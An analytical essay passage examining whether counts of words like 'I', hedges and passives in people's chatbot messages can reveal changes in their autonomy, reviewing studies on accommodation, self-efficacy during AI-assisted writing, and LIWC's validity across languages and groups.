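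Researchers can set pasted material aside. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people, using a dataset that splits the first message of each session into the request, any supporting text, any role the user gives the chatbot, and the remaining phrasing, such as "please" or "can you". However, this may leave little phrasing to count. One user in their paper wrote "please" and "i need" in early sessions, but the last four of that user's seven opening messages had no such phrasing.

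### A reader that isn't a person

People may hedge or say "I" partly for the reader's sake, but it isn't obvious that they would do so for a machine.

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages customers sent to human service agents with messages customers sent to chatbots built on language models. A language model rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. To illustrate the terse style, Zhang and Yu had a model rewrite a polite request for help with a trip as "paris next month. flights hotels?" The rewrite dropped the original's "I'm" and "me".

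These were ordinary service conversations, so the customers who reached a human may have differed from those who reached a chatbot. The pattern still casts some doubt on premise 3, because customers' style differed but the strength of the emotion they expressed did not. A typical prompt would look unusually blunt and self-assured by the standards of emails between people.

A classroom experiment allows a closer comparison, because the same students wrote to people and to an AI in the same chat. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 undergraduates in 17 teams who worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. The teams chatted for about ten minutes in each of five weekly sessions. The researchers analysed four of the sessions, because a technical fault had affected the third. Students used less assent (words such as "yes" and "okay"), less social language and fewer exclamation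 marks when replying to the AI than when replying to one another.

Some of this difference may come from what Alex Ivy wrote. Alex Ivy was designed to raise questions and draw in quiet students, and a question like "What if the parents object?" doesn't invite the answer "yes". Whatever the cause, a student's rate of assent depended on whom she was answering, so counting her words of assent couldn't give a fixed measure of how agreeable or compliant she was.

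### When users match the assistant

People also adjust their language to match their conversation partner's, which researchers call accommodation. If users do this with chatbots, a change in their wording may be a response to the chatbot's wording.

Nixon and colleagues tested this by giving the AI, Alex Ivy, two roles. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in eight it was supportive and encouraged quieter members to contribute. Students used more social language when they replied to the supportive version. The difference was fairly large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but with only 17 teams the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 1.81, and the p-value was .095. This tentatively suggests that the AI's role affected students' wording. The difference was present in the first session and showed no detectable growth over the weeks, though the study was too small to rule out some.

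Positive emotion words became more common in the spoken reflections of students who worked with the supportive version, but students rated it less helpful than the challenging version in every session. Some reflections described the AI as an "annoying cheerleader". The students who worked with the supportive version also reported that their teams were collaborating better, and a count of positive words can't distinguish liking the team from liking the AI.

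Two further results show that such counts could easily mislead someone looking for changes in autonomy. Agreement between human teammates seemed to increase in the teams with the supportive AI, but the trend disappeared when the researchers scored it with LIWC's validated assent category. "We" and similar words became more common in the reflections by about 0.23 percentage points per session, whichever role the AI had. Because every team had an AI teammate, the study can't show whether the AI contributed to this increase, which could also come from students working together for weeks.

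*I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022), an older study, found a similar pattern of early, stable adjustment in 60 people who each talked to Mitsuku, a social chatbot now called Kuki, seven times over three weeks. Coders marked by hand where people revealed something about themselves. People revealed more in conversations where Mitsuku asked more questions, and this link was there from the start and did not strengthen. The researchers didn't count pronouns, but answers to personal questions tend to contain "I", so an assistant that began asking more of them would probably raise its users' I-talk without making anyone more distressed.

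Mitsuku was far less fluent than current assistants, so larger studies of ChatGPT are a better guide to how much people match a modern chatbot. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely than usual people are to use a type of word when the message they are answering contains it. For personal pronouns, the increase was 4.8 percentage points when English-speaking users replied to ChatGPT, compared with 2.8 points in a collection of everyday dialogues between people and about 2 points in technical support chats. Averaged over all the function words in the study, users matched ChatGPT about as much as people matched each other in the everyday dialogues. ChatGPT matched its users about twice as much as they matched it. A shared topic could explain part of these figures, since both sides use more pronouns when they discuss someone's family.

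Studies disagree about whether matching grows during a conversation. Chen and colleagues found that users' rates of "I" and "you" gradually moved closer to GPT-4o's, while hedges showed no reliable trend. GPT-4o uses "I" relatively little, so moving closer to it meant using "I" less. But "I" also became less common during phone calls between strangers, so some of the drop probably has nothing to do with AI. Blevins found no consistent growth in matching in eight languages.

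Other results make even the direction of the change hard to predict. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 312 people a friendly or a direct chatbot to help them find a building on a map. Users didn't broadly adopt their chatbot's style, though their rate of "I" correlated with the chatbot's at 0.29. Since chatbots also match their users, that correlation doesn't show who influenced whom. In 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found that users and AI usually converged in meaning but often diverged in wording.

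### What happens when the model changes

Accommodation matters most for monitoring when a company updates its model or changes its tone, because every user then gets a new conversation partner at about the same time. Blevins's figure allows a rough estimate of the effect. Let *a* be the share of the assistant's messages that contain a personal pronoun, and *c* the increase that Blevins measured. The gap between users' pronoun use after assistant messages with a pronoun and after those without one is then

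gap = c / (1 − a)

If *a* is 60% and *c* is 4.8 points, the gap is 12 points. Suppose an update makes the assistant more impersonal and halves *a* to 30%. If the whole gap is due to accommodation, the share of user messages with a personal pronoun falls by 0.30 × 12, or 3.6 points. This drop would be too small to notice in Ines's messages, but across a hundred thousand users it would look like a clear trend starting on the day of the update.

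Some evidence suggests that users change their wording when they switch models. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who tried GPT-4 after using GPT-3.5. Their phrasing differed more between their last GPT-3.5 sessions and their first GPT-4 sessions than it had among their last GPT-3.5 sessions. These people chose to switch, and the study didn't compare them with similar people who stayed with GPT-3.5 over the same period. They may also have been experimenting with the new model rather than matching its style.

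A company could learn more by releasing an update to a random half of its users first. A difference between the halves would show that the update changed people's wording, but not why. A more flattering assistant, for example, might lead users to match its tone and also weaken their judgment. To tell these effects apart, the company would need to measure users' judgment separately, such as by checking whether they notice an error planted in a draft.

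### What prompts might reveal better than essays

The case against premise 3 is weaker for some features, such as hedges. People have less reason to soften a request with "maybe" when the reader can't take offence, so hedges in prompts might reflect real doubt more often than hedges in emails do. Nobody seems to have tested this, and habit probably makes the difference smaller. About 11% of the requests in Šekrst and Karlić's 2025 sample contained "please", thanks or another marker of politeness or sociability.

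The link between I-talk and distress may also hold in some conversations with assistants. Zhu and colleagues compared six kinds of task and found that people's phrasing differed most from their usual phrasing when they sought social or emotional support. Those messages resemble personal writing more than impersonal writing, and I-talk is linked to depression only in personal writing. Counting "I" only in such conversations would make more sense than counting it everywhere, though the count would still measure distress rather than autonomy.

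The most promising feature has no real equivalent in an essay, whose reader can't take over the writer's decisions. An assistant can, and users' requests differ in how much they leave to it:

- "What are my options if the increase is legal?"
- "Should I refuse?"
- "Here's his letter. Deal with it."

The first asks for information and the second for a recommendation. The third lets the assistant decide whether to refuse, accept or negotiate. This difference is much closer to autonomy than a pronoun rate is, and it changes how we read Ines's two messages. In January she was leaning towards refusing and wanted comments on her letter. In April she wrote "Increase is refused" and left only the drafting to the assistant. Her wording changed completely, but she didn't ask the assistant to decide in either message.

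Šekrst and Karlić measured whether users named the action they wanted. The share of task requests that didn't name it rose from 37% in 2023 to 52% in 2025. Among messages that opened a conversation, which had no earlier turns to make the task clear, the share rose from 32% to 45%. Šekrst and Karlić describe this as delegation, but much of it may only save typing. For example, a user who has just had one song translated and pastes in another leaves the assistant nothing important to decide, though a user who pastes in a landlord's letter without comment may leave it a great deal to decide.

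A person or a language model has to read the request in context and judge what is at stake to tell these cases apart. Even then, a single message may not show where a decision came from. Ines may have written "Increase is refused" because she weighed her options over the weekend, or because the assistant told her to refuse in another conversation the night before.

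## Following the same person over repeated chatbot use

Premise 4 is that the change in Ines's word rates reflects a change in how able or in control she feels, and that the assistant caused it. Most of the correlations behind these markers come from comparing different people, like the 0.10 between I-talk and depression in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*. We can infer little from such a correlation about what happens when one person changes.

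### Differences between people and changes within one person

Suppose three users rate their self-doubt out of 10 every week, and a program measures what share of their words are hedges. Each cell of the table gives the self-doubt rating first and the share of hedges second.

| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2, 3% | 3, 2% | 4, 1% | 3, 2% |
| Ben | 5, 5% | 6, 4% | 7, 3% | 6, 4% |
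| Carla | 8, 7% | 9, 6% | 10, 5% | 9, 6% |

Across the three users, average self-doubt and average hedging correlate perfectly, with Carla highest on both and Ada lowest. But within each user the correlation is −1, because hedging falls over the weeks as self-doubt grows. Perhaps they stop weighing the assistant's drafts and just write "Use that." Someone who knew only the correlation across users would see Ada's hedges fall from 3% to 1% and conclude that she was gaining confidence, when her self-doubt had doubled.

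Pooling all nine readings wouldn't expose the mistake, because the correlation across them is still 0.71. Researchers avoid it by subtracting each person's average from each of that person's readings, which leaves only how far each reading is above or below that average. Real data are rarely this extreme, and a correlation found between people may well hold within each person too. But researchers have to check by measuring both the words and the feeling repeatedly.

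### The precedent of emotion words

Psychologists have made this check for emotion words, which should be an easier case than "I" or the passive because words like "happy" and "angry" name feelings directly. Many researchers had already assumed that people's emotion words reflect their feelings. Some, for example, had used the rise and fall of emotion words in tweets over the day to track people's moods.

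Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, ran four studies in which young adults reported how they felt several times a day. The number of emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict how they said they felt, or the reverse. Readers' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that word counting missed.

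More data might not have helped. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger numbers of observations, statistically significant links between words and feelings emerged, but in three of the six models they ran in the wrong direction. A company with millions of messages could therefore find a highly significant link and still misread it.

*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun and colleagues, 2020) found much the same in speech. Its main analysis covered 185 students who wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day, the students reported their emotions over the past hour. The researchers matched 1,579 of these reports with what the student had said around that time, and tested whether students used certain words more than usual when they felt better or worse than usual. The table gives the standardised coefficients, which can be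 read roughly like correlations.

| What the researchers counted | Link with positive emotion | Link with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| First-person singular | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Tentative words | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Social words ("you", "we", "they") | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Total words spoken | 0.20 | −0.08 |

How much the students talked was more closely related to their mood than any of these kinds of words. Talking about maths went with less positive emotion, one of the few other links that remained after correcting for the number of tests. This link probably reflects what the students were doing at the time. It suggests that words can track a person's feelings indirectly, through her activities, and that the link could disappear when she does something else.

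Research assistants who listened to the recordings partly agreed with the students about when the students felt better than usual (0.37) and worse than usual (0.16), so the self-reports weren't just noise. But the listeners could hear tone of voice, which transcripts and typed messages lack.

Each report came with only about 177 words of speech. If students say "I" at the 9% rate that Mehl gives for ordinary talk, the standard error of each measured rate is about two percentage points, so noise could have hidden a weak link. The researchers estimated that they had an 80% chance of detecting coefficients of about 0.11 or 0.12. They could have missed a link as weak as the one between I-talk and depression, but probably not one strong enough to be useful for monitoring.

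In this study, "I" and tentative words did no better than "happy" and "sad", although function words might be expected to do better because people choose them with less thought. The study measured emotion, so it is still unknown whether the same holds for self-efficacy, which premise 4 depends on.

### Confidence while writing one essay

Park and colleagues' essay experiment is the closest look at self-efficacy during chatbot use. They recruited native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month and gave them up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a topic from an American school exam. Participants could use GPT-4.1 as they liked, and the best tenth of the essays earned a bonus. Before sending each new prompt, participants had to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own, and how much they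 trusted the model to support them. The essay and the prompt box stayed locked until they answered.

The final sample was 302 people, who sent 1,410 prompts, an average of 4.67 turns each. Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn, or about half a point over 4.67 turns, while trust in the model rose by 0.111 points per turn. Self-efficacy fell less for people who trusted the model more. The drop would be about 0.08 points per turn for someone who gave the model the top trust score of 7, one point above the average, and about 0.15 for someone one point below the average.

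An average of half a point could mean that everyone lost a little or that a few people lost a lot. To find out, the researchers had to decide how large a change in one person's ratings counts as real. They used the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference that is unlikely to come from measurement error alone. The usual formula is

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

where SEM is the typical error in a single rating. The √2 is there because the first and last ratings both contain error. Park and colleagues' threshold came to 2.08 points, which implies an error of about 0.75 points per rating. They rounded it to 2, since 3 would have been too insensitive on a seven-point scale. They then sorted the writers by how their ratings moved from a first rating, made before the task began.

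| Pattern of self-efficacy | What it means | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Never moved by 2 points | 56.6% |
| Decrease | Ended at least 2 points lower | 27.5% |
| Recovery | Fell at least 2 points, then returned to within 1 point of the start | 10.9% |
| Increase | Ended at least 2 points higher | 4.0% |
| Reversion | Rose at least 2 points, then returned | 1.0% |

With an error of 0.75 points, a person whose confidence hadn't changed would appear to drop by two points or more about 3% of the time. So error explains few of the 83 writers who ended lower. It might explain more of the 33 who recovered, because a writer who gives several ratings has several chances to show a false dip.

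The table may exaggerate how far losses outnumbered gains. In each of the three largest groups, writers started at about 6 on average, and nobody who starts at 6 can gain two points on a scale that stops at 7. The first rating was also about academic writing tasks in general, while the later ones were about "this writing task". Some people may have lost confidence when they saw the essay question, before the model had done anything.

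Two of the researchers coded the purpose of each prompt. People whose self-efficacy fell used a larger share of their prompts to ask for direct edits than stable writers did, as in "Can you refine this and polish it up?" They also more often asked for a draft and then for edits, or for one round of edits after another. Those who recovered asked for feedback more than those who declined, with prompts such as "This is what I have so far. What do you think?" The feedback result is less certain than the others, since only 33 people recovered and only 105 prompts asked for a review.

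The decliners' essays also contained more of the model's wording and ideas than the stable writers' essays did. Afterwards, the decliners felt less like the authors and less in control of the writing. These results fit the worry about autonomy fairly well, and they came from measuring what people asked for and what they kept. Park and colleagues didn't report how often anyone wrote "I", hedged or used the passive. A count of those words could easily miss the difference they found:

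- "Could you fix my second paragraph?"
- "Could you judge my second paragraph?"

Each request has six words, including one first-person pronoun. LIWC would therefore give both the same pronoun counts, even though only the second leaves the writer to decide what to change.

The study also can't show what caused the fall. People may ask for edits because they have lost confidence, or lose confidence because they see the model improve their prose in seconds, or both. Half an hour on a timed exam essay could also lower anyone's confidence, and the study had no comparison group that wrote without a model. Since there was only one session, we also don't know whether the writers still felt less able the next day.

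### Four weeks of conversations

Longer studies have mostly measured other things. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for four weeks and produced more than 300,000 messages. The researchers asked them to spend at least five minutes a day on it, and randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

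They followed four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm. None of these measures whether people make their own decisions, act on their own values or think they could manage a task alone. Emotional dependence comes closest, but it covers needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. Someone could miss a chatbot badly and still reject its advice. The confident tenant, who believes what her assistant says about the rent but has no feelings for the assistant, would probably score low on both dependence and problematic use.

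By the end of the study, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because everyone used a chatbot and there was no comparison group without one. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the extra use and the loneliness.

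No published study seems to have compared the rates of words like "I" or "maybe" in people's messages with their scores on a validated autonomy scale over repeated chatbot use. The closest is *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which sixty adults talked to a chatbot about stress every other day for four weeks. Before and after each session, they rated their mood, including "dominance", which is roughly how in control a person feels. The study also used LIWC to count types of words in their messages, but it used these counts to compare two groups and didn't test whether a person's words and feelings changed together.

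Their comparison does suggest that a chatbot can shape its users' vocabulary. One group's chatbot had access to sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring each user wore, and it often mentioned this data. That group used slightly more words about the body than the other group (1.76% against 1.45%). The simplest explanation is that people talk about what the chatbot brings up, although the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random.

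### Users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. The users most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives.

Some of the gains were small, such as fixing a door, but others were closer to autonomy. Koh, the father of an autistic boy in Singapore, said he had learned enough from a chatbot to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees, and no longer felt "out of control". Charmaine, also in Singapore, said the emails and meetings AI had helped her prepare had earned her higher pay and her colleagues' respect. People whose lives were unstable tended to report the largest gains.

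Many of the same people worried about losing skills. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable now may not make people more capable in the long run.

The sample over-represents people with good experiences, because those who felt that chatbots had made them helpless would be less likely to use one daily. Several of the researchers also work at Google, which sells such systems. The accounts may still be true, and they are compatible with Park and colleagues' results, because the two studies covered different abilities. Park and colleagues asked writers whether they could finish on their own, whereas the daily users mostly described what they could do with AI. Ines may now answer every letter from her landlord within the hour and yet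 doubt that she could write one without help. A questionnaire that didn't specify whether it meant with or without AI could show a gain, a loss or no change.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) examined a third kind of control, over the conversation itself. In the month-long study, 22 adults exchanged an average of 168 messages with Day, a chatbot the researchers had built to chat like a friend, and then went through their conversations in an interview. The researchers concluded that people and chatbot negotiated control turn by turn, and that neither side simply held it. One participant got tired of answering Day's questions and began asking it questions instead. Others changed the subject, tested whether it would notice nonsense, or refused to share private details.

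Word counts would miss some of the clearest assertions of control in these chats. One participant usually ended the conversation when he got bored, which leaves no words to count. Another switched to Romanian, partly as an experiment and partly to assert her identity, and an English dictionary would have matched almost nothing in those messages. A third noticed that she had started using exclamation marks because Day did, which a program might have scored as growing enthusiasm.

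The researchers looked for agentic wording, such as "want", "decide" and "did", in the interviews but not in the chats. They distinguish agency from autonomy and say they didn't study autonomy. The study therefore shows that people can push back against a chatbot for weeks, but not whether their decisions outside the chat remained their own.

### Other reasons for wording to drift

Suppose a provider finds that the average user hedges less after three months. Before concluding that the assistant has changed how people feel, the provider would have to consider at least five other explanations.

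A person's wording can change over time because their tasks change. A user might first ask about a quarrel over rent and later about recipes and spreadsheets, which give them less reason to write "I" or "maybe". Comparing only similar requests would help, although wording may also change as the same kind of task gets easier with repetition.

Users also learn what they need to tell the assistant. A new user might write, "Hi, I was wondering if you could help me shorten this email." After fifty emails, the same user might write only "shorten". The first message contains function words such as "I", "me" and "if", and the second contains none. Practice alone may explain this difference, even though it looks like a change in personality.

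Many people start using an assistant at a bad time. Ines began when her rent went up, so her January messages may show more distress than usual. Her later messages would probably have looked calmer even if the assistant hadn't helped, because the crisis passed.

A group's average can change because some people stop using the assistant, even if nobody changes how they write. For example, in a group of 100 users who all write the same amount, hedging might account for 6% of the words from half of them and 2% from the other half, for an average of 4%. If 40 of the users who hedge more stop using the assistant, the average among those who remain falls to 2.7%. A provider can avoid this effect by following only people who stay, but it then learns nothing about those who left, who may include the people the assistant harmed most.

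Finally, the assistant changes, and an update that altered its tone could change both the words users copy from it and how much they copy them. In the map experiment by Derner and colleagues, users' rates of personal pronouns correlated with the chatbot's at 0.46 when it was direct, but only at 0.13 when it was friendly.

The Day study shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. The researchers switched Day's style for everyone at once, from persistent questioning to frequent changes of subject on 22 July and back again a month later. Eighteen of the 22 participants experienced at least one switch. If their messages had grown shorter in late July, the cause could have been the new style, summer holidays, or boredom after two weeks with the same chatbot.

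### What random assignment would settle

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If a researcher flips a coin to decide who gets an assistant for three months, the two groups should, on average, have similar landlords, jobs and bad moods, and their crises should pass at the same rate. As long as similar people dropped out of each group, any difference at the end beyond chance would be due to the assistant.

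This design is hard to use for studying messages because the group without an assistant doesn't send any. One solution is to have everyone do the same things at the start and at the end. Both groups could write the same kind of request to the same version of a chatbot, fill in an autonomy scale and a self-efficacy scale, and make a few decisions without help. The comparison would then not depend on which tasks people had brought to the assistant in between. Practice would still affect it, because people with three months' experience would write shorter requests, so the researchers would need to give the other group some training in prompting.

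Another design gives everyone an assistant and randomises one of its features, as Fang and colleagues did with voice and topic. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomised personalisation in a five-day study of 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice about relationships. Some had a chatbot with access to their earlier sessions, some had one with access to their answers to a survey, and the rest had one with no information about them. Several changes over the five days, such as how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than from personalisation. The design can identify the effect of personalisation, but because everyone used a chatbot, it can't separate the effect of using one from the effects of everything else that happened that week.

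Even a perfect trial would settle only the second claim in premise 4, about the cause. It could prove that an assistant makes people hedge less, but not whether they feel any different. To test the first claim, researchers would have to check whether the people whose hedging changed most were also those whose autonomy scores changed most. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 between the two changes would take about 780 people by the usual formula, and more because short messages are noisy. Fang and colleagues had 981 participants. Adding an autonomy questionnaire to a study of that size would take each participant a few minutes.

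Park and colleagues' logs would allow an easier first test, because writers rated their confidence moments before sending nearly every prompt. A researcher could remove the pasted essays and check whether people hedge more, or say "I" more, when their confidence is below their own average, comparing edits with edits and reviews with reviews. Most writers sent only a few prompts, so the result would be rough, and it would concern self-efficacy rather than autonomy. But if hedging doesn't track confidence from one prompt to the next, there seems little reason to trust it to do so over several months.

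## Other languages, dialects and social groups

In English, the first sentence of Ines's January message has four first-person pronouns. If she had written it in Spanish, Italian or Japanese, it would probably have had none, although her doubt would have been the same. Premise 5 is that the relation between feeling and wording holds across languages and social groups, so that relation has to hold despite differences like this one.

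| Language | Sentence | Word for word | First-person pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I think I should maybe refuse this, but I'm not sure I can. | | 4 of 13 words |
| Spanish | Creo que quizá debería rechazarlo, pero no estoy segura de poder. | think-I that maybe should refuse-it, but not am-I sure of being-able | 0 |
| Italian | Penso che forse dovrei rifiutarlo, ma non sono sicura di poterlo fare. | think-I that maybe should-I refuse-it, but not am-I sure of being-able-it to-do | 0 |
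| Japanese | Kotowatta hō ga ii kamoshiremasen ga, kotowareru ka wakarimasen. | refused way good might-be but, can-refuse whether not-know | 0 |

### Missing pronouns

Spanish and Italian speakers can leave out "I" because the verb ending usually identifies the subject. Japanese verbs have no such endings, so the reader has to work out an omitted subject from context. Other languages also mark person on nouns. *Beyond English* (Kučera and Mehl, 2022) gives the example of Finnish, where "my" can be the suffix "-ni" in the middle of a long word, so a program that looks for separate words would miss it.

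When Spanish speakers do write "yo" ("I"), it is often for emphasis or contrast. "Yo no lo firmé" ("I didn't sign it") suggests that somebody else signed the lease. A rise in "yo" might therefore mean that a writer is asserting herself, which is nearly the opposite of the distress that I-talk weakly indicates in English.

Japanese also has several words for "I". A man might call himself "ore" with friends, "boku" when speaking more mildly and "watashi" at work. If he switched from "ore" to "watashi" with his AI assistant, he would be treating it more formally, but his pronoun count wouldn't change. In *Development of the Japanese Version of the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Igarashi, Okuda and Sasahara, 2022), the personal pronoun categories had low internal consistency. The researchers don't consider this a fault, because Japanese speakers often drop "I" and "you". Their defence is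 fair, but it doesn't make the count more informative about a person.

### Politeness and accidents

Politeness can be part of the verb too. In Japanese, "Naoshite itadakemasen ka?" is an ordinary, courteous way to ask someone to correct a letter. Its literal meaning is close to "Can't I humbly receive your correcting it?" The humble verb and the negative ending express good manners, not self-doubt. But a program that counted the ending as a negation would raise the writer's negation score, which was associated with a low sense of power in Körner and colleagues' German studies.

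Languages also differ in how people usually describe accidents. An English speaker might say "I dropped the glass", where a Spanish speaker would often say "Se me cayó el vaso", literally "itself to-me fell the glass". The glass is the subject, and the speaker appears only as the person it happened to. A count of passives would miss this non-agentive construction because it isn't passive, and a pronoun count would include the "me". The speaker is describing an accident in the normal way and doesn't necessarily feel powerless. Simchon and colleagues found a link between passives and powerlessness in English, but it would need to be tested separately in Spanish, with a different list of constructions.

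### How well translated dictionaries agree

Researchers have translated LIWC into many languages. They usually check a translation by scoring the same texts in both languages and correlating the scores. Dudău and Sava (2021), in *Performing Multilingual Analysis With Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count 2015 (LIWC2015)*, did this for 1,753 TED talks in English, Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Romanian. Ramírez-Esparza, Pennebaker and colleagues (2007), in *La psicología del uso de las palabras*, compared an older Spanish version with the English one on 83 pairs of texts, from news to recipes and prayers. The table shows the correlations with English.

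| Category | Dutch | Brazilian Portuguese | Romanian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| First-person plural | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Negations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Anxiety | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Achievement | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Tentative | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Certainty | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

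Counts of "I" match well across languages, even though Spanish and Romanian speakers often omit the pronoun. A talk that uses "I" often in English usually also has more first-person words than average in Romanian. Counts of tentative words match less well, and the Spanish counts barely correlate with the English ones. Some categories match poorly in only one language. The correlation for power words, for example, was 0.71 in Dutch and 0.15 in Romanian.

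A high correlation between two dictionaries means that they rank texts similarly, but their scores can still differ. First-person singular words made up 2.78% of the English talks and 1.17% of the Romanian versions of the same talks, while tentative words made up 2.48% and 4.41%. Comparing these scores directly might lead someone to conclude wrongly that Romanians think less about themselves and are much less sure of what they think.

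Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They argue that the Spanish dictionary can be as reliable as the English one for studying Spanish speakers, but is poor for comparing them with English speakers. This is partly because LIWC covers some languages less well than others. According to Kučera and Mehl, it recognises about 87% of the words in English texts but only 54% in French ones. In *Translating the Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem outside LIWC, in a dictionary for threatening language. The Dutch and German versions worked much like the English original, but some categories of the Italian version were unreliable.

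### Translating the text first

The alternative is to translate the messages into English and use the English dictionary. *Machine Translation as an Alternative to Language-Specific Dictionaries for LIWC* (2020) reports provisional findings that this worked better than translated dictionaries for Dutch, German and Spanish talks.

In *Automated content analysis across six languages*, Windsor, Cupit and Windsor (2019) tested machine translation on 3,447 sentences from United Nations documents. They used Google Translate to translate the Arabic, German, French, Russian and Mandarin versions into English, then compared LIWC's scores for these translations with its scores for the English versions. The average correlation was 0.85 for psychological categories but 0.73 for the group that includes pronouns and other function words, and only 0.65 for that group in Mandarin. People seldom write about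 personal worries in UN documents, so the study is also a weak test of how accurately LIWC would count "I" in Ines's messages after translation.

Translation into English restores missing pronouns, since "creo" becomes "I think", but the translator has to decide which pronoun to restore. The first half of the Japanese sentence above could mean "I should maybe refuse" or "you might do better to refuse", so whether it counts as I-talk depends on the translator's guess. Translation also removes the difference between "creo" and the more emphatic "yo creo", which might have been the informative part.

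Most of these tests also treat the English score as the right answer. This gives an advantage to methods that translate everything into English, which could score best without measuring anyone's feelings better.

### Whether the links with feelings carry over

Premise 5 requires words to have the same relation to feelings across languages, not just dictionaries that agree. For "I", the results from languages that drop pronouns are discouraging. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person singular pronouns were not important to a model that identified depressed users. The researchers suggest that this is because depressed users often left out the subject and because Chinese writers can use "I" to create closeness with the reader. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" and the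 severity of depression in Korean speakers. Grammar may explain this too, but all the participants had bipolar disorder, and a marker that distinguishes patients from healthy people may not track severity among patients.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues also compared women's posts in online forums about depression and breast cancer, and found that vocabulary differed between the two kinds of forum in similar ways in Spanish and English. However, people in a cancer forum have different things to write about than people in a depression forum, whatever the language.

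German is an easier case because its speakers normally have to include "ich". *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* analysed 661,131 messages from 6,962 young people who used the counselling service *krisenchat* and wrote an average of 1,274 words each. It reports that each additional percentage point of first-person singular pronouns went with 5% higher odds of psychiatric symptoms. Each additional percentage point of "we" went with 61% lower odds, although the paper's discussion says that "we" did not predict symptoms.

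A percentage point is a large difference for a word as rare as "we", so it is fairer to compare the two pronouns by standard deviation. Using "I" one standard deviation more was associated with about 13% higher odds of symptoms (1.05^2.46 ≈ 1.13), and using "we" one standard deviation more with about 45% lower odds (0.39^0.63 ≈ 0.55). Both pronoun effects held in German, but "we" was the better predictor.

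Topic could explain much of the result for "we". A teenager who writes about a breakup or a fight with her parents has reason to use "we", and her counsellor may record a relationship problem rather than a psychiatric symptom. The counsellors also identified symptoms from what users told them in the same chats, without a questionnaire. So the study shows that English findings about distress can carry over to typed German, but it doesn't show that pronouns add to what the counsellors could learn by reading the chats.

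In the Spanish study *A Failed Cross-Validation Study on the Relationship between LIWC Linguistic Indicators* (Martínez-Huertas, Moreno and colleagues, 2022), 643 students described themselves in 500 words and completed a Big Five personality questionnaire. LIWC scores predicted personality moderately well when the researchers used all the data at once, but the relationships did not generalise when they fitted the equations to some students and tested them on others.

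Chance may partly explain the failure, because 60 word categories unrelated to personality would still appear to explain about 9% of the variance in a sample of this size. Spanish grammar doesn't explain it, because the equations failed on other Spanish students. The test was of whole equations, so it doesn't show whether any single pronoun effect holds in Spanish. A provider that fitted a separate equation in each country would need to test each one on new people.

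### Black and White English speakers

Markers that work in one English-speaking country may not work in another. English is an official language in at least 58 countries, and Kučera and Mehl point out that even simple words have different associations among them. For example, Australians connect "old" more with age, while Americans connect it more with the past.

The clearest evidence of a difference within one country comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 868 English speakers in the United States, half Black and half White, with the groups matched for age and gender. Participants shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire.

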